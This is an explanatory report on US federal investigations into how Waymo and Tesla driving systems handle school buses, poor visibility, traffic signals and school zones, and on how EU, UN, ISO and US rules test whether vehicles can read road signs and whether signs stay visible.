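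A Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching a bus stopped on the other side of the road with its red lights flashing and both its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent one of Waymo's remote assistants, who advise the cars from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still extended.

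In this case, a person made the mistake. The NTSB has not yet explained why the human assistant gave the wrong answer, or how confident the car's software was that the signals were active. If the car's cameras could make out the extended arms, the software should not have let a single mistaken reply override that evidence, since waiting a few more seconds for a bus does almost no harm.

According to the NTSB, five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus during the stop. Human drivers evidently do this often, and Education Week (2026) notes that some of the districts' videos show people passing buses alongside Waymo's cars. But Waymo can reasonably be held to a higher standard than a single human driver, because a fault in its software affects thousands of cars and the company can correct it in all of them at once.

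On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. These are nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. The agency opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. It will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

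Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". It said it would answer NHTSA's questions. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

NHTSA's statement that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the fix is hard to interpret. The agency has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, and the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. As an illustration, if the count covered 9 school weeks before the fix and 27 after, and the cars drove the same amount each week, 75% of the incidents would have come after a fix that did nothing. If the true share was 55%, the weekly rate fell by about 60%. Most of the incidents could therefore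 have come after the fix whether it helped a good deal or not at all.

The fix may even have corrected the fault it was written for. The January pass had another cause, and nobody has published an explanation for most of the others. Waymo's figure has its own weakness, because a citation requires somebody to record the pass and the police to act on it, and schools are closed for much of the summer. The number of passes per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus would be a far better measure. NHTSA may be able to calculate that rate, because in December 2025 it asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

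### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has more to do with the weather. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and added software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By its March 2026 review of the evidence, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes examined, FSD either did not recognise that its view was impaired or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. In other crashes in similar conditions, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

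Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have left some crashes unreported.

These are concerns, and NHTSA has not yet found that the cars have a defect. On 18 March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA must take this step before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

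None of the nine crashes is recorded as a missed traffic sign. They are still relevant to sign detection because the same cameras detect both signs and vehicles, and glare or dust that can hide a car can surely hide a sign, which is much smaller. NHTSA also suspects that the drivers did not know the system's vision was impaired, which would have left them little reason to take over.

In July 2026, NHTSA demanded measurements that public research on sign reading mostly lacks. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla how far away its system can detect something and how far away it can identify it. Tesla must give both distances for clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the fog density or visibility where known. If it has no such figures, it must supply the nearest tests it has done or explain how it expects performance to change. The identification distance is similar to a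 reading distance, although the request does not mention signs specifically.

The investigation is narrower than its title suggests. NHTSA limits it to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear itself, and gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlights may clear. Wipers and headlights do not completely solve the problem, and if Tesla answers only what the agency asked, ordinary wet nights will remain poorly documented.

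### Red lights and school zones

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It covers 2,882,566 vehicles (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The agency had 58 reports at the time, including 14 crashes (Carrier Management, 2025). The reports describe cars running red lights and entering lanes against the direction of traffic.

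These reports do not establish whether the cameras missed the red light, the software assigned it to the wrong lane, or the planner failed to respond to it. NHTSA says in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it will assess how well FSD detects traffic signals, signs and lane markings, and how it responds to them. Tesla asked for more time, and in January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of the answers to 23 February. At that stage, the agency had not reached a conclusion about the cause.

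The evidence is thinnest for Tesla's robotaxis. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that they exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three video links from the petitioner and no known crashes. On 9 October NHTSA opened a file, covering about 1,000 vehicles, to decide whether to grant the request for an investigation. Opening the file does not mean that NHTSA believes the allegation.

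If the allegation is true, the hard part may be determining whether the limit is in force, rather than reading the number on the sign. A school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours, when a light flashes, or when children are present. A car could read "20" correctly and still drive at 35 because it wrongly concluded that the zone was inactive. A map can store where the zone begins and its usual hours, but those hours can be wrong when a school closes early or holds an event.

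A Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA's account does not suggest that the car missed a sign.

### No confirmed case of an altered sign

There appears to be no confirmed case of a deliberately altered sign causing a crash or a traffic violation on a public road. The federal documents on Waymo and Tesla contain no such case. The cases in which altered or false signs fooled production cars, from McAfee's strip of tape to the printed posters of 2025, were all tests by researchers.

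This is evidence against the most alarming version of the security view. The sticker attacks have been public since 2017, and vandals often damage signs. If altering a sign were an easy and attractive way to cause crashes, somebody would probably have done it by now.

Investigators would find it hard to notice an attack that did not end in a crash. Austin could count how often Waymo cars passed its school buses with the stop arm extended because the buses have cameras that record this. Ordinary junctions rarely have such cameras, so a car that runs an altered stop sign on an empty road or misses a sign in fog may leave no public record. A wrong speed limit on the dashboard is even less likely to leave one, since drivers are unlikely to report it.

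Investigators would have a better chance of spotting an altered sign with a driverless fleet. For each school bus incident, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the relevant signs and signals and provide video starting at least 30 seconds before the violation. Such footage would show a poster over a stop sign, but investigators might miss a small sticker unless they were looking for it.

### What a car must prove before it goes on sale

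The United States has no federal rule that requires a car to read traffic signs. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Its main tool is to demand information, which can force a company to reveal how its cars failed, but only after they have failed on public roads. Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million, if it failed to answer NHTSA's December 2025 letter properly.

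In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 made intelligent speed assistance compulsory for new types of car from July 2022 and for all new cars from July 2024. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958 sets the technical rules, which include a test drive on public roads during which the system must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance.

A threshold based on distance gives little weight to short zones, which are often the ones that matter most. On a 100 km route with 15 school zones, each 300 m long, a system that misses every school zone can still be right for 95.5% of the route, so these misses alone would not make it fail. The system may also take its limits from a map, so a good result does not prove that the camera can read signs well. The test drive does not have to include fog, heavy rain or snow.

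Euro NCAP, a voluntary programme that gives new cars star ratings for safety, goes further in one respect. Its assessment of speed assistance has given credit for understanding conditional limits, such as a lower limit that applies only when the road is wet. This rewards systems that can interpret the small plate under a sign, but the assessment does not check whether the camera can still read that plate in the rain.

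UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. The system must obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. It must also detect conditions that reduce how far it can see and compensate for them, for instance by slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

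For the original 60 km/h version, the sensors must detect what is ahead from at least 46 m. With a reaction time of 0.9 seconds, the car covers 15 m before it brakes, and to stop in the remaining 31 m it must slow at about 4.5 m/s². A car can usually brake that hard on wet asphalt but not on packed snow. The duty to slow down in poor visibility is therefore as important as the minimum range. The range requirement applies to traffic ahead and does not set a distance for reading signs.

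Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles in the EU to define the conditions in which a vehicle can operate, including the weather. The vehicle must recognise when it is about to leave those conditions. A company can satisfy this rule by keeping its vehicles off the road in snow, which is safe but does not improve how well they read signs in snow.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may fail to read a sign through fog even though the lens is intact and the software runs as written. Manufacturers that follow the standard must identify the conditions that could trigger such a failure, test the known ones and search for others until the remaining risk is acceptable. Bad weather and worn signs are clearly triggering conditions. The standard is voluntary unless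 a law or contract requires it, and it sets no minimum for the share of signs a system must detect or the distance at which it must read them.

These rules cover altered signs less clearly. ISO 21448 leaves security attacks to other standards. UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to assess and reduce the risk of attacks and to monitor for new ones. The EU has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation's annex lists threats such as tampered software, false radio messages and attacks through a vehicle's external connections, but it does not list stickers on road signs.

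Manufacturers must also consider relevant threats that are not on the list, so an approval authority could reasonably ask about altered signs, but it could just as easily accept an assessment that never mentions them. None of these texts prescribes a test of whether a vehicle can read altered signs, or of whether it can read signs in fog, heavy rain or snow.

### The duty to keep signs visible

Some missed signs are the responsibility of whoever maintains the road. In the United States, FHWA's national manual on traffic control devices requires road authorities to use a method for keeping signs reflective enough at night. On a stop sign, the white lettering must return at least 35 candelas per lux per square metre and the red background at least 7. The white must also be at least three times as bright as the red, a ratio that matters to cameras as well as drivers.

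Authorities must have a method and use it, so an authority that inspects its signs on a reasonable schedule complies even if some of them are below the minimum on a given night. The manual also advises, but does not require, authorities to keep signs clean and cut back vegetation that hides them. If approaching drivers cannot see a stop sign in time to respond, the authority must put up a warning sign ahead of it. A driverless vehicle also benefits from the warning sign if its software can interpret it.

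These minimums were chosen for human eyes, and a camera with a short exposure, or one facing a sign with snow on it, may need more. Directive (EU) 2019/1936, which amended the rules on managing road safety, requires member states to pay particular attention to whether drivers and automated assistance systems can read and detect road signs and markings. It covers motorways and other main roads, but many stop signs are on minor roads outside its scope. It also does not specify the distance from which a camera must be able to read a sign.
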